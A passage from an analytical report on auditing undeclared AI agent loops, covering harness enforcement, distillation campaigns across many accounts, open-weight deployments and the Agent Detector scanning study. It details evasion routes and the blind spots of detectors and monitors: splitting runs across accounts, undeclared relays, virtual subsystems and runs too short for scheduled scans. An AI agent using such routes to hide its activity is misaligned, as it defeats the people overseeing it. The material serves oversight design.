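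An operator could show the auditor a cleaned-up version of the code. To check for this, the auditor can hash the standing instructions and tool descriptions in the code and compare the results with the hashes in the provider's log. A match shows that the code contains the same text as the logged requests, but some settings may have been different at the time. The dates in the code's change history can help the auditor check those.

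*Approval logs* are necessary when the code sends each action to a separate approval system, such as a ticket queue, because the harness alone then doesn't show who decided. The auditor compares the approval times with those in the provider's log, which can expose rubber-stamping even if the operator's own times are wrong. An approval dated after the result suggests that someone filled in the log later or that the clocks were out of sync. These logs contain employees' names and working hours, so a sample of days with the names replaced by codes would usually be enough at first.

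In a *supervised inspection*, the operator's own staff run the program on harmless data while the auditor watches. The auditor asks them to withhold one approval and checks whether the action goes ahead anyway. This is the hardest step to fake, but it only shows how the program behaves on the day of the visit. It also takes several people's time, so it suits cases where the loop could do serious damage and the documents conflict.

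Some cases will stay open, for example because the operator may have deleted the program or the engineer who wrote it may have left. The auditor should record such a case as unresolved rather than treat the missing records as evidence of guilt. The provider can still require the operator to declare anything that runs on the account from then on.

### The 2026 enforcement against outside harnesses

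The closest anyone has come to such an audit is a campaign against customers who used flat-rate subscriptions to run other companies' harnesses. Anthropic and Google sell subscriptions that include their coding agents, Claude Code and Antigravity. In early 2026, many subscribers were using their subscription logins to run independent harnesses such as OpenCode and OpenClaw.

This was expensive for the providers. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* estimates that a person sends dozens or perhaps hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can generate thousands of requests. VentureBeat quotes a user who thought a month of heavy use on Anthropic's $200 plan could easily have cost more than $1,000 at API prices.

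On 9 January Anthropic began refusing subscription logins from third-party harnesses that presented themselves as Claude Code. *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a developer's account, attributes the blocking to checks on the client program's identity. Customers who paid by the token with an API key could still use the same harnesses. Anthropic gave no notice, and according to this account it did not state the rule explicitly in its published terms until about six weeks later.

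Some subscribers had their accounts banned as well as losing the use of their harness. According to VentureBeat, Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Claude Code, acknowledged that the abuse filters had automatically banned some accounts by mistake. By 10 January, Shihipar said that Anthropic had lifted all the bans it knew of (PiunikaWeb, 2026). He also said that outside harnesses create unusual traffic without the usage data that Claude Code reports, which makes it harder to fix faults and help customers.

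Anthropic went further on 4 April, when it stopped covering outside harnesses under its subscriptions. The company said they "put an outsized strain on our systems" (TechRadar, *Bad news Claude users*, 2026). Subscribers who wanted to keep using them had to pay separately, and The Next Web (2026) put the increase for some at up to 50 times their previous monthly cost. To soften the change, Anthropic gave a one-time credit worth a month's subscription (The Decoder, 2026).

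A few days later, Anthropic made another mistake when it suspended the account of Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and had since joined OpenAI, over "suspicious" activity. *Anthropic temporarily banned OpenClaw's creator from accessing Claude* (2026) reports that he regained access within hours, after his post about the suspension went viral, and that an Anthropic engineer told him the company had never banned anyone for using OpenClaw.

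The software company MindStudio describes another error, in which Anthropic charged a customer extra and the customer could not at first get the money back. Another developer found that the word "OpenClaw" in a project's recent change history could make Claude Code refuse requests or charge more for them. Anthropic admitted to "a bug with the third-party harness detection" and offered the affected users a refund and a month's credit. The detector had apparently reacted to text in the customer's project instead of identifying the program that sent the request.

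In May Anthropic announced that outside tools could return to its paid plans, with a separate monthly credit to pay for them. The credit was due to start on 15 June, but Anthropic paused the change that day. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) explains that third-party apps still draw on the ordinary subscription limits for now. In October Anthropic added monthly API credits to several plans, so subscribers have a second permitted way to run their own programs.

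Google's enforcement began in February. Varun Mohan, who leads Antigravity, said that a massive increase in what he called malicious usage had degraded the service for other customers. PiunikaWeb reported that Google blocked accounts that used Antigravity mostly as a channel for other software, which in many cases generated over 90% of their traffic. According to VentureBeat, Mohan conceded that some of these users had not known this use was against the rules.

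On 27 February Google readmitted everyone it had restricted for using outside tools. A reply on Google's developer forum, in the thread *Appeal for API access disabled / Lost access to gemini-cli/Antigravity*, describes an automated unban for all affected accounts. In the same thread, a user who worked for a conservation non-profit complained that Google had blocked him the day after he corrected the offending setting.

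The rule remained in force, and the disputes continued. In *Appeal Request* (2026), a student whom Google had banned on 23 June insists that he used only the official Antigravity program. He wrote that he could not revoke any outside tool's access because he had never granted any. Nobody outside Google can tell whether he was right. In its error message, Google said only that he had violated the terms of service, and an accusation without a date, tool or request is very hard to disprove.

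In the most widely publicised case, a developer posted on 28 November that Google had disabled his entire account while he was trying to verify his identity for Antigravity. The notice said the account appeared to be one of several used to break Google's policies, possibly by a bot. *Google Antigravity and Gemini Neon* (Copes, 2026) traces the lock to Google's fraud checks, which were triggered because the owner had just activated a gifted trial on a long-unused account. According to *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026), Google called the lock a false positive unrelated to AI use and compared its checks to a bank's fraud monitoring.

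Google rewrote the Antigravity terms on 1 December. Violations now affect only a customer's access to Antigravity, not the rest of their Google account, and the customer can appeal. Sharma (2026), in *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy*, also reports that developers may now run Antigravity's harness inside other coding tools. Google still forbids them to share accounts or use the login to access its models without that harness.

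### What carries over to undeclared loops

Both companies were enforcing rules about price and capacity. Subscribers could run agents, including long unattended ones, if they used the right program or paid the right rate. An audit for undeclared loops would have a different purpose, and the technique that worked best in 2026 would help little.

An identity check tests whether a request came from the provider's own client. Claude Code would pass this check even while running all night with automatic approval, and a third-party harness that required a person to confirm every step would fail. The ordinary API has no official client to compare against, because customers are expected to write their own programs.

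Google's focus on accounts with mostly outside traffic is easier to adapt. A provider could flag an account only when long unattended runs make up most of its requests. This would wrongly flag fewer customers, which matters most when offenders are rare, but it would miss an operator whose undeclared loop is a small part of a busy account's traffic.

The wrongful bans are a warning about accuracy, because the detectors made mistakes even in deciding whether a request came from the official program, which is much simpler than deciding whether a person approved an action. The published accounts do not include an error rate. Anthropic said it had lifted the mistaken bans that it knew of, but gave no number. Google readmitted all the users it had restricted, so the reversal does not show how many had been restricted by mistake. A provider that pilots an audit of loops should record the outcome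 of every flag, since this is the only way to replace the invented 2% with a real figure.

The speed of the corrections is not very reassuring either. Steinberger and the owner of the locked Google account both recovered access within about a day, but their posts had gone viral. The customer with the wrong bill received a refund only after a complaint drew more than a million views. As Sharma points out, most people in the same position have only an appeal form. An audit would therefore need to set the same deadline for deciding every appeal, regardless of who filed it.

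Google's December terms are a good model for penalties because they limit the loss to the service where the violation took place. The equivalent for an API customer would be to suspend one key and leave the rest of the account running. Google also says it warns users before disabling a service, although PiunikaWeb found that the February blocks came without warning. Anthropic reserves the right to enforce its login rules without notice, which may be reasonable when misuse is slowing the service for everyone else. But when an undeclared loop has been running harmlessly for months, the provider can usually wait another week for its operator to answer a question.

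The permitted routes probably did more to get users to comply than any ban could, since most users wanted to run their tools and had no particular wish to hide. A ten-minute declaration with no late penalty might work the same way. It would also make the remaining offenders harder to identify. If declarations reduced the share of customers with undeclared loops from 1% to 0.2%, the better detector in the first example would be right about 47% of the accounts it flagged instead of 82%, even though its error rates hadn't changed.

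The 2026 cases were also discovered because their traffic strained the providers' computers, which a loop as small as the backup program would never do.

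## Agent loops spread across many accounts and providers

The checks described so far examine one customer at a time. An operator who ran a loop through hundreds of accounts under different names might look like hundreds of unremarkable light users. No published study covers agent loops hidden in this way. The closest evidence concerns a different offence, known as *distillation*, in which AI companies used thousands of accounts to collect the outputs of a rival's model and train their own models on them.

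### The campaigns against Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes three distillation campaigns to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. About 24,000 fraudulent accounts made over 16 million exchanges (one request and its reply) with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

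Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. These networks use cloud platforms as well as Anthropic's own API, and they replace accounts as Anthropic bans them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The largest was Alibaba's, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Moonshot made over 23 million in the same months, and DeepSeek made 12.1 million in 14 days. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, apparently without telling those customers.

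These are one company's claims about its competitors. The White House made a similar accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), and PC Gamer reports that the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander". A RAND researcher quoted by TechInformed suggested that Anthropic might have published in February to strengthen the case against selling China more chips. For an auditor, the number of accounts and how heavily each was used matter more than who was behind them, but even those figures depend on Anthropic having grouped the accounts correctly.

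### Requests per account

Dividing the number of requests by the number of accounts and the number of days gives a daily rate per account, assuming each account made an equal share of the requests. Most of the figures come from the September report. The 45-day figures for Alibaba come from a letter Anthropic sent to two US senators in June, which eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* describes.

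| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Days | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 | about 860 |
| Zhipu, one processing system | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 282 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarded requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | under 6 |

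A limit of 100 requests a day would have flagged the accounts in the first two rows and missed the rest. Someone who has two or three short conversations with a chatbot can easily send six requests, so a limit low enough to catch Moonshot's forwarded traffic would flag many ordinary customers. The even split is surely wrong in detail, but correcting it may not help much. If a tenth of Moonshot's accounts had carried half the requests, those accounts would still have averaged only 28 a day.

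The two rows for Alibaba differ widely because they cover different periods. The average account sent 26 requests a day over six weeks, but about 860 on the busiest day, when far fewer accounts sent far more traffic. The Zhipu figure is probably too low, because Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to the company in the same ten days. If the same 273 accounts had sent all of them, each would have averaged about 1,100 a day.

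The same calculation gives the number of accounts needed to hide a large loop. In the earlier example, the drafting firm's third key sent 16,400 unexplained requests a day. The firm would need 19 accounts to send that many at the per-account rate of Alibaba's busiest day, and about 2,900 at Moonshot's rate. Few businesses would do this to avoid filling in a form, but an operator facing strict liability or the refusal of a licence might, especially since proxy services already sell this kind of access.

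Anthropic detected all of these campaigns. They show that a provider can find operations with very low volume per account, but not how often it does, because nobody knows how many it missed. The planted test loops suggested earlier would measure that rate only if the provider spread each one over many accounts.

### What linked the accounts

Because Anthropic could learn so little from volume, it had to rely on features the accounts shared. Its February report names several kinds of evidence but doesn't give the number of accounts each one linked. The last column of the table is an inference about who else might show the same pattern.

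| Evidence | How it appeared in the campaigns | Who else might show it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods | An agency paying for several clients |
| Timing | DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic | Unrelated jobs that all start on the hour |
| Request metadata | Details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff | Customers who installed the same harness |
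| Infrastructure | Network addresses and other technical traces overlapped | Users of one office network or VPN |
| Outside information | Partners had seen the same actors; MiniMax's traffic fitted its public product plans | Anyone whom a partner has misidentified |

Each kind of evidence can fail. According to the September report, the first of Alibaba's two main pools of accounts used virtual payment cards, disposable email addresses and connections routed through home internet addresses. A provider therefore needs several kinds of evidence that agree, and a cloud company or reseller may hold some of it.

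Outsiders have studied timing most closely. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) starts from the way such programs usually work, with a fixed number of workers that each send a request, wait for the answer and then send the next. Suppose eight workers share 40 accounts, pick one at random for every request, and spend 80% of their time waiting for answers. Individual accounts switch between busy and idle, but the total number of requests in progress stays close to six, because it can never exceed eight.

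Khilar measures this by dividing the variance of that total by the sum of the variances of the individual accounts. The ratio is about 1 for unrelated users. When workers that are busy a share *p* of the time pick at random among *M* accounts, the ratio is (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/*M*), or about 0.2 in this example. The calculation doesn't use the content of the requests.

The method works best when the provider already knows some of the accounts. Given a fifth of a group, Khilar ranked the other accounts by how well their timing fitted with that of the known accounts. Within 20 minutes, a member of the group outranked an unrelated account 92–100% of the time for four common ways of sharing accounts, and 64–81% of the time for several others. The good results held when Khilar added simulated groups to real traffic from Chutes, a public platform for running models.

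Searching that traffic without a starting point was much less successful and missed the simulated groups it was meant to find. It did find a real group of 46 accounts that each completed between 183 and 191 requests in an hour, almost all to the same model. A later search limited to busy accounts found another group of 56. Nobody outside Chutes knows who runs these groups, and sharing accounts in this way may be legitimate there.

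Khilar found that an ordinary company that spread one queue of work over ten keys looked exactly like a campaign. So if honest groups outnumbered dishonest ones by ten to one, only about 9% of the groups found without a starting point would be dishonest. Khilar also found that when simulated agents kept the same key for a whole task, timing was no better than chance at linking their accounts. Keeping one key per task is a natural way to run an agent, so timing may fail on the very programs the declaration rule covers.

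Prompts can also link accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) hid 50 colluding accounts among real chat users and looked for groups of accounts whose questions were unusual when taken together. When the colluders sent problems from a training dataset, the monitor detected them in 86–100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Most of the accounts it flagged were colluding, but it flagged only 12–31% of the colluders. Customers benchmarking a model from several accounts triggered it about as often as a real campaign did.

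The colluders made up at least 14% of the accounts in those tests. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable. For a provider with 200,000 customers, 2.5% is 5,000 accounts, roughly the number that forwarded Moonshot's requests. A starting point again helped a great deal. Given 30% of the colluders, the method recovered 96–100% of them, although with thresholds chosen in hindsight and the group's size known in advance.

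An auditor looking for loops could match standing instructions and tool descriptions more easily than topics, because copies of one harness usually send the same instructions and descriptions. A match is strong evidence that the copies belong to the same operator if that operator wrote the harness, but it is nearly worthless if thousands of people downloaded it.

### Why a loop is harder to divide

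Harvested requests are easy to distribute because they are independent, so any account can send any prompt in any order. A company may not need its own accounts. According to the September report, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. An agent loop needs live replies in the right order, and each request has to contain the history that led up to it. The rest of this argument is an inference from that difference, and none of the published cases tests it.

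Suppose the drafting firm runs 40 sessions a day of 410 requests each, all at one provider, and tries to hide them by giving each session its own account. This conceals the firm's name and total volume, but each account still contains one complete unattended run, about twenty times the limit in the declaration rule. An auditor who measures run length would find 40 loops and have a reason to contact all 40 account holders, even if the auditor didn't realise that the accounts belonged to one firm.

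The firm could instead change accounts after every 20 requests, so that no account exceeds the limit. Each session would then need 21 accounts. But request 21 would still repeat the text of request 20, so hash matching could connect the two, as it does within one account, if the provider searched across all its customers.

Even without a match, the new account would look odd because its first request would include twenty earlier replies that the provider had never sent to that account. This can happen innocently, such as when someone continues a private conversation from a work account, or when a company's software switches keys because one has reached its usage limit. But it would be difficult to explain a hundred accounts that all begin this way, night after night.

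To make the log searchable across customers, a provider that mixes a secret key into its hashes would have to use the same key for every customer. Otherwise, identical text would produce different hashes. The provider should ignore matches in the standing instructions, since unrelated users of a popular harness share those. A match in the later history is much stronger evidence, because two strangers are unlikely to have received the same output from the same server at the same second.

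Changing accounts also costs the operator money. Providers generally keep one customer's stored computation separate from another's, so the model has to process the whole history again after each change. For the median request in TraceLab, the collection of coding sessions described earlier, the model would have to process about 119,900 tokens instead of 875, or 137 times as many.

### What each of several providers would see

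If a harness alternates between three companies' models, each request would still contain the history, including replies from the other companies' models. A provider could therefore count steps it had not served, but it could not check them against its own log, and it would have no record of anything after its last request. Ordinary routing software produces the same mixture of models when it sends each request to the cheapest suitable one.

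Dividing the work by type would leave each provider with much less of the activity to see. In a task of 60 unattended requests, one company's model might make the plan, another's write the code and a third's check the result, with the harness passing each only the text it needs. If the requests were split evenly, each provider would see only 20, which is within the limit.

The September report describes a real operation that came fairly close to this arrangement. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude wrote as more than 4,700 invented people. Over two weeks in April 2026, these personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users, or roughly 36 messages per persona per day. Another company's model suggested replies for the real people the studio hired to appear on video calls, and an image model produced the profile pictures. The studio reached Claude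 through proxy services and many throwaway organisations.

The declaration rule would probably cover these personas, since they messaged strangers without anyone's approval and the strangers were not authorised to give it. A provider reading the requests would have had trouble noticing the operation. According to Anthropic, the standing instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, and neither the deception nor the charges to users were visible within any exchange. Anthropic found the operation but does not explain how. The case only partly supports the argument about loops, because the personas were answering messages rather than working through a long task.

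Intermediaries can split the record of an agent loop into smaller pieces. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on distillation. According to MeriTalk, the agencies found that the companies doing it spread their activity across model providers, cloud platforms and API aggregators, which offer several companies' models through one interface. AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns* adds that some aggregators automatically jumble users' metadata. If a loop ran through an aggregator, the aggregator might hold the only record of the whole sequence, and an audit limited to the model providers would miss it.

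### Acting against the operator

Banning accounts one at a time does little against a network that can replace them. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Some accounts in that second pool were also carrying requests for DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic also banned the accounts behind a platform that gave biology researchers access to Claude from countries Anthropic does not serve, but the platform's operator was back within days.

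Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind a group of proxy accounts and act against all the accounts together. It also has classifiers that recognise distillation by its content. Khilar cites an October 2026 post in which Anthropic says these classifiers often lead to a ban within two hours, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Such a classifier would have little to detect in an undeclared loop, because the loop's requests may be indistinguishable from those of a declared loop.

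Enforcing a declaration rule against an organisation would mean counting each operator's requests across all its accounts. This is simple when the accounts share an invoice, but a proxy service hides who the operator is. One account in the September report belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. An auditor who treated that account as one operator could mistake the customers' separate work for a single agent loop. The reseller's customer list would prevent this mistake, if the reseller is honest. Anthropic says that MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company.

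The account holder may also be a victim. In another case, hackers used a company's stolen API key for about three weeks while attacking other organisations. Auditors who traced the activity only as far as the account would have blamed that company.

Identity checks are a milder response than a ban. When Anthropic detects signs of unauthorised resale, or of use from a country it does not serve, it can require the account holder to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. Unlike the routine checks described earlier, these apply only to suspicious accounts. An honest customer would lose some time but keep the account. The operator of a network of several thousand accounts would need a convincing identity for each, which is possible with stolen documents but presumably expensive. Passing the check would not show whether the customer runs a loop.

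Mistakes are more serious when a provider acts on whole groups of accounts, because one wrong link can cut off every account a business has. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against bans of all kinds in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans. That is about 11% of the appeals and one in 270 of all the bans in that period. The true share of mistakes could be higher, since some people who lose an account unfairly will open another or go elsewhere instead of appealing.

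### Sharing evidence between companies

Only a comparison of records would reveal a loop split among providers. AI companies already share some information about abuse. In February Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud providers and the authorities, and in some cases its partners' observations helped it attribute a campaign. It also told the other labs involved what it had learned about the dating apps. According to ExecutiveGov, the September advisory recommends that companies go further and correlate activity across model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators.

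Fraud indicators such as network addresses and payment details could show that two accounts at different companies belong to the same operator, but not that the accounts were working on the same task. To show that, the companies would have to compare hashes of the text itself, because each company tokenizes text differently and hashes of token blocks would not match. They would need to agree on a common format and hash each message with a shared secret key.

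The law limits what providers may exchange. In the European Union, network addresses and payment details can be personal data, so a provider needs a legal ground for passing them on and may share no more than the purpose requires. Preventing fraud is a recognised purpose, but it is less clear that enforcing a reporting rule would qualify. Competition law is also a concern, because rival providers could misuse information about one another's customers and volumes. Many providers also have contracts that promise business customers confidentiality.

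In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies legal protection when they shared indicators of cyber threats, if they first removed personal information unrelated to the threat. An undeclared program that answers a shop's email is unlikely to count as a cyber threat, so legislators who wanted providers to look for agent loops split across providers would probably have to write a specific permission to share information into the declaration law itself.

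Banks have dealt with a similar problem for decades. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and some customers split a large deposit into smaller ones to avoid the report. Banks must therefore add together the transactions they know one person has made in a day, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime, called structuring, even if the money is legitimate. A declaration rule could likewise count an operator's accounts together and forbid operators to split a run to stay under the limit.

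Banks have some advantages that AI providers lack. They verify customers before opening an account, and dollars are easier to add up than fragments of a task. Banks also send their reports to one government office, which can combine them, and American law lets banks share suspicions of money laundering with one another. Even so, the authorities have penalised innocent people. The US tax agency seized money from small businesses that regularly deposited less than $10,000 in cash, and in 2014, after public criticism, it largely stopped seizing money that came from a legal source. A company that gives each of its teams a separate account could look just as suspicious to a provider, so an accusation of splitting should rest on evidence of intent as well as the pattern of use.

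## Open-weight models and deployments outside the provider's view

An operator could avoid a provider's audit without needing thousands of accounts by using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The company that trained the model then has no log of the requests, although another company often does. How much an auditor can find out depends mainly on who runs the model and on whose machines.

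### Four deployments and the records they leave

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of agents that employees run without approval, lists many routes from an agent to a model, including cloud platforms, hosting services, aggregators and programs that run a model on the user's own computer. For an audit, these routes fall into four cases.

| Deployment | Who holds the requests | What an auditor could request, and from whom | What may stay hidden |
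|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model resold through a cloud platform | Cloud company | Request log, customer's identity and bills, from the cloud company | Requests sent to the same model through another seller |
| Open-weight model on a hosting service | Hosting company | The same records, from the host; customer list, from any aggregator | Requests sent to another host |
| Open-weight model on rented hardware | Operator | Renter's identity, type of machine, hours and network volume, from the cloud host; server log and harness code, from the operator | Content and purpose, unless the operator cooperates |
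| Any model on the operator's own machines | Operator | Code, logs and a scan of the computers, from the operator; records of the agent's actions, from banks and websites | Nearly everything, if the operator refuses |

When a *closed model is resold through a cloud platform*, such as Azure OpenAI or Amazon Bedrock, little changes for the auditor except whom to ask for records. The cloud company usually runs the model, so a rule that bound only the model's developer could send the auditor to a company with no record of the requests. Whoever serves the model should be required to keep the logs.

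An open-weight model on a hosting service, such as Groq, Together AI or Fireworks AI, leaves the same kind of log, because the harness still has to send the history with every request. The methods for linking requests and recognising loops therefore still work, unless the host offers zero data retention. But many companies can host the same weights, and each sets its own terms, whereas the developer of a closed model can put a declaration clause into every contract. Canale and Soulis point out that most harnesses can switch to another service by changing one setting. A declaration duty would therefore have to bind all hosts by law.

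Aggregators may hold a fuller record than any single host. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) used data from the aggregator OpenRouter, which records whether each response ended in a tool call. If OpenRouter could also link requests into sessions, it could estimate how long unattended runs last without anyone reading the requests or responses.

When an operator runs an open-weight model on rented hardware, nobody else has the requests. The cloud host might notice a very large deployment, but one firm's loop may be too small to stand out. If the drafting firm from the earlier examples moved the 16,400 daily requests on its third key to a rented server, and each reply contained 214 tokens, the median in the TraceLab coding sessions, the server would have to produce about 3.5 million tokens a day. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases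 of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) gives a speed of 32.9 tokens a second for Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot. At that speed, one stream of replies would take just under 30 hours to produce a day's output. Servers normally handle many streams at once, so a single installation could probably carry the whole load.

A host can detect a model's size more easily than its traffic. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. A host renting out machines with that much memory could infer that the customer was probably serving a very large model, but a chatbot for the customer's staff would need the same machines as an autonomous agent. To tell them apart, the auditor would need the log kept by the customer's serving software. The customer could delete entries, but an empty log would be hard to explain if the host's figures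 showed that the processors had been busy all night.

In the last case, the operator runs *a model on its own machines*. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio can run an open-weight model on an ordinary computer without any external traffic, and Taboga notes that OpenAI's GPT-OSS models can run on consumer graphics cards. The auditor can ask for the code, scheduler settings and logs, but has no second copy to check them against. If the operator runs only the harness locally and calls a closed model elsewhere, the provider still has its log.

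Chan and colleagues suggest that courts or regulators could consider visibility measures when deciding the liability of people who deploy their own agents. An operator who had kept proper logs would then be in a better position after an accident, which would give honest operators a reason to keep records. It would have little effect on an operator who expected never to be caught.

### How much usage goes to open models, and how good they are

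Most public figures on open-weight usage come from OpenRouter. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens that passed through it, found that closed models received about 70% of them on average over roughly a year. Taboga estimates that the share of OpenRouter's tokens going to the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI then fell from 62% in one week of January 2026 to 23% in one week of July, although the number of tokens they received nearly tripled.

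The other 77% went to both open-weight models and other companies' closed models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) gives the open-weight share directly for one week in April, at 48.4% of tokens but only 15.3% of spending. On those figures, the average token from a closed model cost about five times as much. The pattern was similar in late May, when Anthropic received about 42% of OpenRouter's revenue on 11% of its tokens, according to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026). For an audit of loops, the share of tokens matters more than the share of revenue, since a cheap model can take as many steps as an expensive one.

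Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter carries only about 2% of the world's token use. Its customers have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models, so they probably use open-weight models more than most businesses do. However, its figures leave out every model that runs on private hardware. Use is also heavy in research, where *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that 44% of the year's language-model papers that used a single model family had used an open-weight one. But researchers have particular reasons to want a model they can inspect and modify.

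None of these figures gives the share of agent loops. Borri and colleagues come closest. They counted the tokens in responses that ended in a tool call and found that these rose from 8.5% of OpenRouter's total in September 2025 to 76.8% a year later. That count includes short loops and agents whose users approve every step, but it suggests that a large part of the open-weight traffic now comes from harnesses rather than from people chatting.

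Open models trail the best closed ones by months rather than years. The research organisation Epoch AI put the average gap since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its general capability index. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap is wider in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months as of October, and the UK AI Security Institute found four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

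Public tests may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. This may be because some models were trained on the public questions.

Even with a ten-month lag, the best open models of December 2026 would match the closed models of February, when Claude Opus 4.5 was already available. METR expected that model to complete nearly five-hour tasks half the time. The backup program and the refund bot need far less capability than that, so their operators could use an open model with little or no loss of quality.

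### Searching the operator's own computers

If nobody else has the requests, the auditor could look for the agent on the computers where it runs. Canale and Soulis built an open-source program for this, Agent Detector, and tested it in November 2026. It scans a Windows computer every hour for connections to known model services, running programs, settings and traces of past use. It doesn't read prompts or files, or block anything. When it finds an unapproved agent, it shows the user a notice to acknowledge.

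Canale and Soulis argue that typical behaviour, such as staying connected to an outside service and repeatedly running commands, is not enough on its own to identify an unfamiliar agent. They say every agent has a *behavioural twin*, a program that behaves identically but is connected to a service unrelated to AI. One of their test agents was a script that contacted Anthropic's API every five seconds and sent a command to the computer's command line each time. Its twin was the same script connected to a public index of software packages.

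Let β(*p*) stand for everything observable about how program *p* behaves, such as the processes it starts and the number and timing of its connections. A behaviour-only detector is a function *f* of β alone. If an agent *a* and an ordinary program *b* behave identically, β(*a*) = β(*b*), so *f* must return the same result for both. It either misses the agent or wrongly flags the ordinary program. The detector lacks identifying information, namely the names of the software and of the service at the other end of the connection.

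Every request in a provider's log went to a model, so the provider doesn't have to work out whether a program was using AI. It still has to separate agents from chat and batch jobs.

The test used 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components that were not agents on their own (such as a program that called a model but had no tools) and 9 harmless workloads. Three of the harmless workloads were behavioural twins, and most of the others were ordinary programming tasks. Each case ran five times. Canale and Soulis compared Agent Detector with a search for known program names and with two behaviour-only rules. The narrower rule flagged any program of certain common types, such as a Python script, that had an encrypted web connection and had started a command line. The broader rule did the same for programs of any type. The table shows what each method flagged in most of the five runs when it ran with ordinary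 user rights.

| Method | Agents found, of 12 | AI components found, of 3 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrower behaviour rule | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Broader behaviour rule | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 3 | 0 |

Both behaviour rules necessarily flagged all three twins in every run, because each twin had the connection and the command line that the rules looked for. They also flagged a routine installation of a software package. On the test workstation, the broader rule also flagged a popular code editor and the Windows file manager.

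Agent Detector avoided these errors by checking first whether the program was in contact with a model, and only then whether it was running commands. Its perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the synthetic agents were unusually easy to see. Their connections and command lines were open almost all the time, and the scans began within seconds of their start. Canale and Soulis had also corrected two faults after seeing earlier results on the same cases. With only 12 agents, the 95% confidence interval for the share it would find runs from 74% to 100%. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the argument about twins is limited too, since a better behaviour rule might use finer details, such as the delay between a model's reply and the next command, though they did not test one.

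Agent Detector's failures are more useful to an auditor. It missed an agent that reached its model through an undeclared relay, a server that passes requests on under an unfamiliar name. It also missed an agent that ran for five seconds and finished before the scan, and one inside Windows Subsystem for Linux, a virtual environment whose programs and connections do not appear in the main system's lists.

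Agent Detector detected intermittent agents only some of the time. One test agent made a call every ten seconds and closed its connection five seconds later, and the detector caught it in 15 of 40 scans at random moments. It could also miss agents that stayed connected. Some model companies share network addresses with unrelated websites, so the detector has to rely on Windows' temporary record of recently used domain names. In a test with four such services, it could not identify any connection after five minutes, although all the agents were still connected. An hourly scan would therefore usually miss an agent that had been connected to one of these services all day. Anthropic has its own published address range, which avoids the problem.

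These timing limits would make the backup program hard to detect. If it runs for two minutes each night, a scan on a fixed timetable could miss it every night for a year. Scanning once an hour at a random minute would instead give about a 1 in 30 chance of overlapping with the program on any given night, and about a 64% chance of overlapping at least once in 30 nights.

All of this requires the computer's owner to install the detector and leave it running. Canale and Soulis do not aim to catch deliberate evasion, since a user with administrator rights can switch the scan off or move the agent somewhere the scan does not cover. A missing scan report is a warning sign, but an operator hiding a loop would probably never install the detector on that machine.

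The detector suits a company that wants to declare its loops but doesn't know about all of them. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employers' policies. A company with such employees could file a false declaration in good faith, and scanning its laptops before filing would help prevent this.

### Evidence from networks, websites and banks

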